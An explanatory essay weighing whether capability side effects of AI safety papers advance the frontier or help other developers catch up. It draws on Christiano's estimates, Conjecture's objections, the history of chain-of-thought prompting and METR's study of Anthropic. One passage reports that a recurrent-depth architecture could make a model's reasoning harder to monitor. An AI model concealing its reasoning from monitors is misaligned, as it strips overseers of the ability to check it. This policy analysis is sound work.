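# Do the capability gains from AI safety papers advance the frontier or only help others catch up?

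## What is the difference between advancing the frontier and helping others catch up?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, for instance by making them more honest, more predictable or easier to monitor. Some of this work also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks. A *capability externality* is an increase in an AI system's general abilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. Such gains may speed up AI progress and leave less time to make AI safe, and researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to hold some safety work back. Much depends on whether a gain makes the leading developers' systems more capable or helps other developers catch up with them.

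Whether a paper advances capabilities depends on whose capabilities are meant. Suppose a university team finds a way to train a language model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and publishes the method with its code. The method works, and it also raises the model's score on a general reasoning test from 60 to 62 per cent. One large laboratory has been doing something similar for a year, and its engineers learn nothing from the paper. A rival laboratory hadn't thought of the method and adds it to its next training run. A start-up that works with a freely downloadable model gains the same two points within a week.

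Many safety methods lower capability scores, a loss researchers call a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its later behaviour. The paper reports a marginal effect on general capabilities, apparently a small loss, which its researchers expect minor changes to fix. They care about the loss because developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that reduces capabilities only slightly. By the same reasoning, a technique that raises scores should spread quickly, bringing both its safety benefit and its capability externality.

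### What counts as a general capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains capability externalities with three models. A researcher tries to improve model A's score on a safety measure. The result could be model B, which scores higher on safety and the same on everything else, or model C, which scores higher on safety and is also more capable in general. Model C's extra capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that it is hard to tell whether model C is safer overall, whereas model B is a clearer improvement. They don't treat the extra capability as bad in itself, since a more capable system can avoid some mistakes, though it can also do more damage.

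They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a sequence of decisions. A worksheet in the same paper gives a longer list: prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, optimisation, the ability to do research, efficiency, scalability, data generation and compression, recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems), helpfulness, informativeness and following clear instructions. Specialised applications such as climate modelling don't count as general capabilities.

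Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety separates capability gains from commercial value. A system that customers trust will sell better, and the revenue may speed up AI development. He accepts that this happens but thinks the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also points out that researchers can measure general capabilities, while almost any activity in the field, including public discussion of AI's dangers, might attract investment.

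Critics reply that people seldom keep to the distinction. People often use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes an AI system more useful, which includes nearly all successful safety work. Work on reliability has commercial value because unreliable systems are hard to sell. So does work on honesty, because a company can't safely deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods. Under a broad enough definition, safety research is a branch of capabilities research. For example, a chess program that wins more games is more capable, and it also does more of what its programmers wanted.

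Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer this for truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, while calibration and honesty are safety goals that researchers can pursue with little effect on accuracy. The university team's method could therefore be a calibration result that also raises accuracy, and the team could try to improve calibration without the accuracy gain. This separation works less well for helpfulness and following instructions, which are also on the list of general capabilities. Both are close to what many alignment researchers are trying to achieve, and both are what customers pay for.

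The narrower meaning is still the better one for asking about the frontier. A chatbot that embarrasses its owner less often may earn more money without being any closer to doing AI research on its own. But the boundary is a matter of degree, and measurement doesn't make it easy to draw. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, was motivated by the unclear relation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities.

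### Four situations a paper can land in

The *frontier* is the most capable set of systems and methods that any developer has at a given time, published or not. A *frontier-advancing gain* takes the leading developers beyond what they already had. A *catch-up gain* brings other developers closer to what the leaders already have. Which of these a paper produces depends on the state of the world when it appears:

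- The leading developers already use the technique.
- One leading developer has it and the others don't.
- Nobody has it, but a leading developer would soon have found it.
- Nobody has it, and it would have come much later.

If the leaders already use the technique, the two extra points in the university team's paper are only a catch-up gain. The paper improves the systems of the start-up and every other developer that was behind, but the best system in the world stays the same.

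If only one leader has the technique, the best system again gets no better, but the beneficiaries now include that leader's closest rivals. The AI developer Anthropic had this worry about a 2026 study of how far AI was speeding up its own research. Staff of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company on the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

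McCandlish also said that the material was commercially sensitive, and a company has reason to keep valuable methods from competitors regardless of its views on safety. So the redactions don't prove that Anthropic has techniques its rivals lack, but they show that people inside a leading laboratory think this likely enough to act on. A catch-up gain of this sort can also advance the frontier, if a rival with more computing power or better methods elsewhere adds the missing technique and overtakes the developer that had it first.

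When nobody has the technique yet, publishing it advances the frontier for the length of the *rediscovery lag*, which is the time the leading developers would have taken to find the same technique without the paper. If three laboratories are already running similar experiments, the lag may be a few months, and the paper gives everyone a small improvement that much earlier. After that, the world is roughly where it would have been anyway, except for whatever people built on the improvement in the meantime.

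A long lag gives a gain more time to matter but doesn't make it larger. A trick that adds half a point on one test still adds only half a point, even if nobody else would have found it for five years. Gains are more worrying when they have both a long lag and a large effect, as when an idea changes how the whole field trains its models.

The two sides of the dispute tend to have different situations in mind. One side holds the *marginal view*, that a safety paper's side effects should be judged by the difference they make to total progress, which is usually very small (under 1 per cent for safety work as a whole, on one informal guess). Its defenders picture a technique that the leaders already use or would soon have found, in a large industry where many engineers are looking for the same improvements with far more computing power than any safety team has.

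People who urge more caution often worry about ideas that would otherwise have come much later. Some of them think that people concerned with AI safety are unusually likely to have such ideas, because they think harder than most about what very capable systems would look like and look for designs more interesting than a bigger version of the last model. Others worry about competition, and for them it is bad enough if a paper only helps other developers catch up with the leader.

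Both sides could be right about the papers they are thinking of, but the standard test for an externality doesn't distinguish between these papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on its safety goal and also on something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. This is good practice and would detect the university team's two-point gain, but the team would be comparing its model with its own starting model. No experiment in the team's laboratory can show whether Anthropic or OpenAI already had the same gain last year.

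### How fast the frontier is moving

The claim that a gain is "tiny next to the industry's pace" is easier to assess with a unit for both the gain and the pace. One such unit is *effective compute*, E = C × A, where C is the number of operations used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some reference year. A developer that uses 10²⁶ operations with algorithms twice as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶. Buying twice as many chips raises effective compute by the same factor as finding a method that needs half as many operations.

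A gain of "a few per cent" can't be judged without its unit, because a small rise in a test score can reflect a large rise in effective compute. If a method lets a developer reach the same score with 4 per cent fewer operations, A rises by about 4 per cent. But suppose, using invented numbers, that a method adds two points to the university team's score, that doubling effective compute would have added four, and that the relation is steady over that range. The two points are then worth half a doubling, or about 41 per cent more effective compute, which would be a substantial gain if it held for the largest models. Often it won't hold, because a method that helps a small university model may do little for a model trained on thousands of times more computation, or may duplicate something already in that model's training.

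The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, is a common measure of how fast the frontier advances. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference between the two figures doesn't mean much, because they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Both put the frontier's gain at somewhat more than one point a month, and a safety paper's contribution would have to be detectable against that pace.

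Some developers may be moving faster than others. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a little-known news site. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased when METR studied them. Someone who judges the frontier by released products will therefore place it too low, and may mistake a gain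 that only helps others catch up for one that advances the frontier.

METR's own measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each task in a collection, fits a curve relating each AI system's chance of success to that time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50 per cent. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about 21 per cent a month, so a one-time gain of 3 per cent from a safety method would be small by comparison.

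The measure has known weaknesses, though. It depends on the tasks in the collection. When METR (2026) changed them in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the collection it was using in August. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

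Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts built on such tasks badly overstate what AI does in real research, and that the gap is widening. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support him. By the company's own estimate, its agents in October 2026 completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That is far short of a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that would take a person a week. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. If Naam is right, the frontier is advancing more slowly than the charts imply in the work that matters most for further progress, and a given gain from a safety paper is a larger share of the total. Even so, OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour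 tasks doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

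## Why do some researchers think safety work adds almost nothing to the pace of AI?

Paul Christiano has made rough estimates of how little safety work adds to the pace of AI. He works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. From 2017 to 2020 he helped OpenAI develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. Critics blame the method for speeding up the industry, so Christiano has had good reason to think about side effects, but he also has a stake in the answer.

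In early 2023, in the discussion under the online post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano estimated that if 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried at all about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He thought that even 10 per cent more people working directly on capabilities would probably add only about 3 per cent. He called this a rough argument from general considerations and said people should look at the facts of any particular case.

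### Four reasons to expect a small effect

Christiano makes the same case in an essay defending his work on human feedback. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, quotes the essay's central claim that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". The argument for this claim has four premises.

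Safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, so their total contribution to capabilities would be modest even if each contributed as much as anyone else. They probably contribute less than that, because they aren't trying to advance capabilities. A team that wants a model to admit ignorance chooses experiments that test honesty, and has no reason to spend a month making training 5 per cent cheaper. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from 2021, Christiano said that changing the world a lot usually takes quite a bit of effort, and that people who worry about large accidental harms are often making a big quantitative mistake. When someone asked how his research might have made things worse, he listed five possibilities in rough order of plausibility and put hastening dangerous AI last.

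The other two premises apply to everyone in the field. Extra researchers bring diminishing returns, because several teams often work on the same idea and only the first success adds much. Compute also limits progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas and hiring more researchers doesn't produce more chips. Larger training runs also raise effective compute without any new ideas. If larger runs account for half of the growth in effective compute, and 10 per cent more researchers would make algorithms improve 6 per cent faster, then effective compute would grow only 3 per cent faster, which is Christiano's figure.

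### Rebuilding the figures

Christiano gave no derivation, but a simple model, which isn't his, reproduces both numbers. Let N be the number of capabilities researchers and S the number of safety researchers. Let q be what a typical safety researcher adds to capabilities, as a fraction of what a capabilities researcher adds. The research labour that goes into capabilities is then N + qS. If the pace of progress rises with the power λ of that labour, safety researchers increase the pace by

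(1 + qS/N)^λ − 1.

The exponent λ measures how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 23 per cent if λ is 0.3.

An exponent of 0.3 fits Christiano's second figure: 10 per cent more capabilities researchers give 1.1^0.3 = 1.029, an increase of 2.9 per cent. For his first figure, suppose there are ten safety researchers for every hundred capabilities researchers, and that each contributes a fifth as much to capabilities. Together they count as two extra capabilities researchers, and 1.02^0.3 = 1.006, an increase of 0.6 per cent. (If safety researchers are a tenth of all researchers, there are about eleven for every hundred capabilities researchers, and the result is 0.7 per cent.)

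The values of λ and q are guesses that happen to fit, so the table shows how the results change with the exponent when q stays at one fifth.

| Exponent λ | 10% more capabilities researchers | Side effects of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The side effects stay below 1 per cent if the exponent is about 0.5 or lower. Even with no diminishing returns, they reach only 2 per cent, because the first two premises already make the number small.

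There is some weak evidence that the exponent is well below 1. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds that the number of employees at some frontier companies has at least doubled every year. If the exponent were 1 and nothing else changed, the pace of progress at those companies would also have at least doubled every year. The best models' yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown much more slowly, if it has grown at all. A low exponent could explain this, but new ideas may also be getting harder to find, which would hide the effect of the extra staff, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level.

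The value of q is harder to defend. With an exponent of 0.3 and ten safety researchers per hundred, safety researchers add less than 1 per cent only if q is below about a third, meaning that each contributes less than about a third as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Sam Altman would presumably put the fraction much higher. In the interview he said that capabilities and alignment work are "almost the same thing", and that progress on each had helped the other. If that were literally true, q would be close to 1 and safety researchers would add 2.9 per cent. Christiano rejects the idea that being more capable makes systems safer, but he agrees that much of what makes AI safer also makes it more useful.

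The fraction also differs between kinds of safety work. Dan Hendrycks said in the same discussion that he couldn't name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. That would put q near zero for interpretability. Christiano thought such work often has a capability externality well above zero, particularly when it gives real insight into what models are doing. Neither offered a measurement, and a single value of q for the whole field hides their disagreement.

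Conjecture is suspicious of low guesses because investors, journals and the press reward advances in capabilities far more than alignment, so a researcher whose work has a large capability externality gains from believing it is small. One fifth could still be right, but a researcher choosing the value for their own project should probably ask someone else to check it.

### How many researchers there are

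Christiano only supposed the 10 per cent figure, and the available staff counts don't settle whether it is right. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Only the technical staff matter much here, since policy analysts rarely find ways to improve a model.

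The estimate draws on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and the final number for each organisation is an intuitive guess. The total may well be too low. A reader noticed that the 2025 analysis had raised the 2022 edition's figures for earlier years, and inferred from the size of the revisions that the true number of technical researchers could be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200. The analysis's author replied that part of the revision came from a new method, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size.

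Capabilities researchers are harder to count. Epoch AI collects staff numbers for AI companies but warns that they aren't directly comparable. For instance, many of OpenAI's employees have support jobs whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff. There is also no agreed line between a capabilities researcher and an engineer who keeps the computers running.

The best we can do is try several headcounts. If 600 safety researchers equal a tenth of the capabilities workforce, there are 6,000 capabilities researchers, and the model gives an increase of 0.6 per cent. With 20,000 capabilities researchers, the increase falls to 0.2 per cent. With only 3,000, and 1,200 safety researchers, it rises to 2.3 per cent. The headcounts alone can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than ten, and some plausible combinations exceed Christiano's 1 per cent limit.

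An estimate that counts only capabilities researchers at the cutting edge should count safety researchers the same way. Conjecture points out that few machine-learning researchers work at the cutting edge, which is a reason to prefer a figure like 3,000, but most safety researchers don't work there either. Of the roughly 600 people in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 40 are at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Comparing those 85 with 3,000 capabilities researchers brings the increase back down to 0.2 per cent. This is probably too low, because readers of the analysis thought its figures for the large companies were too small, and because people outside the companies can influence the frontier through what they publish.

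The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers also changes over time. According to the analysis, technical safety staff grew by 21 per cent a year, which would bring them to about 730 in 2026. A commenter estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. At those rates, a ratio of ten to a hundred would fall to about nine to a hundred after one year, and the side effects of safety work would make up a slightly smaller share of progress.

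Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort, because AI agents now complete some research tasks. If companies use these agents mainly for capabilities, safety's share of research effort is smaller than its share of researchers. Agents could also make a good published idea more valuable, since a company could try it out at once without taking staff off other work. The model cannot represent this second effect.

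### Do safety researchers have better ideas?

The model assumes that a typical safety researcher contributes less to capabilities than a typical capabilities researcher. Some critics think the opposite may be true. In the 2021 session, a commenter, apparently Beth Barnes, later of METR, replied to Christiano that if people worried about AI safety are broadly right, they must be right about some important things that the rest of the field gets wrong, and so might contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. The commenter added that Christiano sometimes overestimates how obvious things are to other machine-learning researchers. A critic in the 2023 discussion made a similar point, citing Christiano's early work on human feedback as an example.

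In the model, this means that q is greater than 1. If each safety researcher contributed as much as three capabilities researchers, ten of them for every hundred capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 8 per cent, far above Christiano's limit. To double the pace, each would have to contribute as much as about ninety. An average that high is hard to believe, but a few people with exceptional ideas could matter a great deal without raising the average much. A single decisive result could also change the field's direction, which an average doesn't measure.

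Christiano agrees that safety researchers have many interesting ideas, but he thinks most of them are irrelevant to progress and that capabilities researchers have plenty of interesting ideas too. He thinks the field persistently overrates clever ideas and underrates simply spending more money on bigger models. Where people concerned about safety have accelerated AI, he thinks it was almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner than others would have, especially when OpenAI trained the large language model GPT-3.

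According to Christiano, some people who cared about safety built GPT-3 deliberately, expecting it to be a big capabilities advance, rather than as a by-product of safety research. He thinks deliberate work like this is a much more plausible source of acceleration than the side effects of safety papers. Some people worried about AI did see earlier than others how much could be achieved with larger models, and they had an outsized effect because they built one. On this account, Barnes's argument could be right about these people without showing much about the effect of safety papers.

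The critic in the 2023 discussion then narrowed the complaint, saying that safety researchers working on their own ideas weren't much of a concern. The critic thought it was more damaging when they tried to win prestige with leading laboratories by making transformative ideas work, or tried to persuade the whole field to experiment with more varied designs. Making transformative ideas work to win prestige is close to deliberate capabilities work.

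Christiano applies a stricter standard to work that deliberately advances capabilities. Some laboratories have argued that they should build larger models sooner so that they can study those models' safety problems. He is more sympathetic to objections to this kind of work, partly because people advance capabilities more when they aim to. He also thinks much safety research on more capable models can wait until such models exist anyway. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for going faster unpersuasive, though he doesn't regard the question as settled.

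Other critics think the distinction understates the safety community's responsibility for AI progress. People worried about AI helped to create OpenAI and Anthropic, which have produced much of the last decade's progress. If founding them counts as capabilities work by the safety community, the community's share of total progress is far above 1 per cent. One defence is that few other researchers took very powerful AI seriously at the time. Many researchers at the leading laboratories now do, so one more safety researcher should make less difference than before. The critics answer that most of these researchers are following fashion, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still speed up its development by working out what should come next.

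The history of the companies matters to someone deciding whether to start another one or encourage talented people to join the field. It is much weaker evidence about a paper on calibration or monitoring by researchers who don't plan to build a larger model. Christiano's figure covers that kind of work, and GPT-3 doesn't refute it. But the figure shouldn't reassure anyone about a safety team whose actual job is to make a product work well enough to launch.

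### What if every safety researcher reasoned this way?

Conjecture objects that the marginal view is "dangerous decision theory". One researcher may speed up AI only negligibly, but if every alignment researcher ignores small accelerations, the total could grow quickly. Many collective harms arise this way. A city gets smog when a million drivers each dismiss the effect of their own car because it is too small to notice.

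Christiano's estimate, however, already covers all safety researchers together. He supposes that a tenth of all researchers do safety work and that none of them worry about advancing capabilities as a side effect, and he still finds that the whole group speeds up progress by less than 1 per cent. In the model with 600 safety researchers and 6,000 capabilities researchers, one safety researcher speeds up progress by about 0.001 per cent. Adding up 600 such effects gives 0.6 per cent, which matches the group's effect to within rounding, though diminishing returns make the true total very slightly smaller. The total could be much larger than the sum only if safety researchers' results strengthened one another, so that two researchers together advanced capabilities by more than twice as much as one.

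The objection is stronger against Christiano's 2021 argument, which was about himself. He said that even if he worked full time on advancing the field, he would be a small part of that effort. Almost any capabilities researcher could say the same, and together they produce nearly all of the progress. But he also said that he was a much larger share of the work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner, and this comparison also holds for the safety field as a whole. On his later figures, safety researchers would together add less than 1 per cent to the pace of AI while doing most of the technical work on making it safe.

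Even with everyone counted, the estimate is incomplete because the model includes only the research that safety researchers do themselves. If their work makes AI products more attractive, companies may earn more, buy more chips and hire more capabilities researchers. Suppose safety research led companies to employ 5 per cent more capabilities researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, the new staff would speed up progress by about 1.5 per cent, more than twice the direct effect of 0.6 per cent, before counting any extra chips. Christiano thinks safety research that makes products more viable has little effect on the overall pace, and he puts more of the blame on companies that deliberately create excitement about their products. But he doesn't separately estimate the hiring and investment that safety research causes, and a modest amount of either would take the total above 1 per cent.

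## Do the leading laboratories already have the techniques that safety papers describe?

Christiano's estimate concerns the total contribution of safety researchers. Defenders of the marginal view also argue that an individual paper, even one with a large capability gain, doesn't advance the frontier if the leading laboratories already have the technique. For example, a university team might publish a method that halves the cost of training, when the leading laboratories have used it since last year. If most safety papers are like this, the field could produce many capability gains without advancing the frontier. Outsiders can seldom check whether the laboratories already have a technique, because the laboratories keep much of what they know private.

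### Who would have had the technique anyway

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse AI or people who defend against misuse. Their answer depends partly on *counterfactual possession*, which is whether a reader would have had the knowledge even without the publication. An attacker who would have worked out a trick alone gains little from reading about it. Likewise, a laboratory trying to build a more capable model gains little from a safety paper if it would have had the technique anyway.

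Whether a reader would have had a technique anyway depends on the reader as well as the paper, and readers also differ in how well they can understand and apply what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not so capable that they would have had it anyway. For a typical safety paper, the developers in this zone are probably a little behind the leaders, as the marginal view predicts.

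"The leaders already have it" can mean that at least one leader does or that all of them do, and the first is much more likely. Suppose there are four leading laboratories, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of already having a given technique. The chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, while the chance that all four have it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A paper on the technique would therefore rarely be new to all four, but it would nearly always be new to at least one. Even if each laboratory's chance were 80 per cent, at least one would lack the technique 59 per cent of the time. In reality the chances aren't independent, because laboratories hire one another's staff and read the same papers. This makes it more likely that all four have a technique, and also more likely that none does.

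A researcher might also argue that another team would soon publish the same method. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual publication and think researchers should ignore it when deciding whether to publish. One reason to agree is that two teams could each publish a harmful result because they expected the other to. A researcher who publishes because every leading laboratory already uses the method doesn't have this problem, since the laboratories would keep using it even if no university published anything.

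### How often people find the same thing

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, and in 1961 Robert K. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He held that even when only one scientist seems to have made a discovery, another would usually have made it before long.

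This is only a weak reason to expect short rediscovery lags, because a list of duplicated discoveries doesn't show what share of all discoveries were duplicated, and the duplicates can be years apart. Simultaneous discovery is most likely when many people have the same tools and face the same problem. Several people will therefore probably discover a safety method that follows naturally from a newly released model, while a method that comes from an unusual theory may have only one discoverer.

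The history of *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is a good test because both sides of the dispute rely on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked for the answer alone. Gwern reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that in July 2020 early users found it could often solve them if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Some users had direct access to the model, and others reached it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

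Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, uses a simple model to explain why writing out the steps of a problem helps an AI solve it. If a problem has n steps and the AI gets each one right with probability P, it solves the whole problem with probability Pⁿ. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, which raises P. With five steps, raising P from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of a correct answer from about 59 to 95 per cent. Gwern guesses that a model might need to be more than ten times larger to get the same improvement without the technique.

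The online post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* contains an early example. Its author used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to propose a way to add up a list of numbers, then had separate copies of the model carry out the parts. The author called the idea unoriginal and thought any patient person with a spare hour could reproduce the results.

Christiano says that chain-of-thought prompting appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He worked at OpenAI then, though outsiders can't verify the internal discussions. Gwern says that EleutherAI, an open research group, later rediscovered the technique, as did several academic teams who called it a "scratchpad" or "chain of thought". According to Christiano, people also independently developed several tools that let a language model carry out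 a task in many steps, such as AutoGPT and LangChain, and adopted them before they worked well. He doubts that such innovations depend much on any one inventor.

### Obvious ideas that nobody uses

Conjecture draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It compares research to a market, which becomes efficient only when competition is heavy and well-informed people work to make it efficient. It argues that the few researchers at the cutting edge faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so good ideas could go unused. It grants that something like learning from human feedback might have come eventually, but warns researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone.

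Its example is that chain-of-thought prompting took "a few years" to become known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon. The dates suggest a shorter delay of roughly 17 months. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper appeared 19 months before the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting. Users found the trick about two months after the GPT-3 paper, and Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely before the later paper appeared.

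Even so, 17 months is a long time in AI. Matuschak describes the episode as people discovering, a year and a half late, that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought. If such a simple technique could go without wide use for that long, others could too.

Christiano and Conjecture disagree about how much the delay in publicizing chain-of-thought reasoning slowed AI progress. Conjecture thinks it slowed progress drastically, because once the technique was public, many groups trained their models to use it, and the more impressive results attracted customers and investment. One of its examples is PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022. Christiano thinks the delay had almost no effect. He says that laboratories had discussed the idea many times, that people try it when they want a model to do mathematics, and that it became popular around the time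 of PaLM because PaLM was large and capable enough to benefit. When he made this argument in 2023, he also questioned whether training on chains of thought had produced a big gain, since he believed that ChatGPT and the leading programming models didn't use it.

Conjecture was right that the technique would matter. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they answer, and these models have become mainstream. It is much less clear that publicizing the technique earlier would have brought them forward by 17 months, because the first reasoning models relied on stronger underlying models than GPT-3 and much more training, which a prompting trick did not provide.

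Conjecture's argument about competition has also weakened since 2023. The leading companies now compete fiercely for customers and employ many more researchers, so they should miss fewer simple improvements than they did in 2020. AI agents that can run small experiments also help find these improvements. But more competition doesn't help much with ideas that need months of work before they show any benefit, because every company has a reason to put those off.

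### Knowing an idea and making it work

Christiano and Conjecture could both be right about chain-of-thought prompting, because many people knew the idea long before it became common practice. Christiano says it spread slowly because access to GPT-3 was limited and the technique didn't yet work very well. The AI Dungeon experiments support him. In the comments under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, its author admits almost quitting several times while looking for prompts that worked, and another user who tried the method got nothing nearly as impressive. GPT-3 also kept making mistakes when adding large numbers.

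Gwern says the ability seemed to emerge only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Smaller models made too many errors at each step to benefit much. A laboratory that tried the technique on a small model in 2019 could reasonably have dropped it and still truthfully said in 2022 that it had known about the idea for years.

The rediscovery lag therefore depends on what counts as having a technique. For chain-of-thought prompting, the lag was zero or less if it is enough that someone at a leading laboratory had thought of the idea, but it may have been more than a year if the laboratory must have been getting better results from it. The stricter standard is better for judging whether a paper advanced the frontier, because an idea doesn't improve a system until someone applies it. A paper with no new ideas can still advance the frontier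 if it leads a top laboratory to take an old idea seriously, for instance by showing that it works on a large model or by solving the problem that made people give up on it.

Leading laboratories sometimes have a method working before outsiders can read how to do it. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for training a comparable model in January 2025. OpenAI was therefore at least four months ahead of the public literature, and probably more, since it must have developed its method before the preview. A safety paper that described something similar in December 2024 would have looked like a breakthrough to most readers, even though OpenAI already had such a method.

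An idea can also go the other way, from a published paper to a frontier model. OpenAI built part of its GPT-6 Astra model with a method called "recurrent depth", according to Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*. Such a model passes its data through the same block of computation repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning without writing more text. The online analysis *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* attributes the claim to The Information, which likened OpenAI's approach to one that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025 and tested on a model with only 3.5 billion parameters. OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

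If the report is accurate, OpenAI used a published idea at a far larger scale about a year and a half later. That wouldn't prove it learned the idea from Geiping's team, because its own researchers may already have been working on recurrent depth. Geiping's paper also wasn't safety research, and the method alarms safety experts because it could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But safety papers raise the same difficulty, because when a laboratory adopts a technique after publication, outsiders can't tell whether the paper gave it the idea, sped up work it had already begun or made no difference.

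### What the laboratories still publish

It has become harder to find out which techniques the leading laboratories already have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

Young AI companies also publish very little. According to a *Science* article quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, a July 2026 preprint found that privately held AI companies worth more than $1 billion accounted for one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025, and that more than half of the companies had never played a leading role in a paper. This is weak evidence about the frontier, because most of these companies are far from it and the count leaves out public companies such as Google and Meta. The count also gives minor and major papers equal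 weight.

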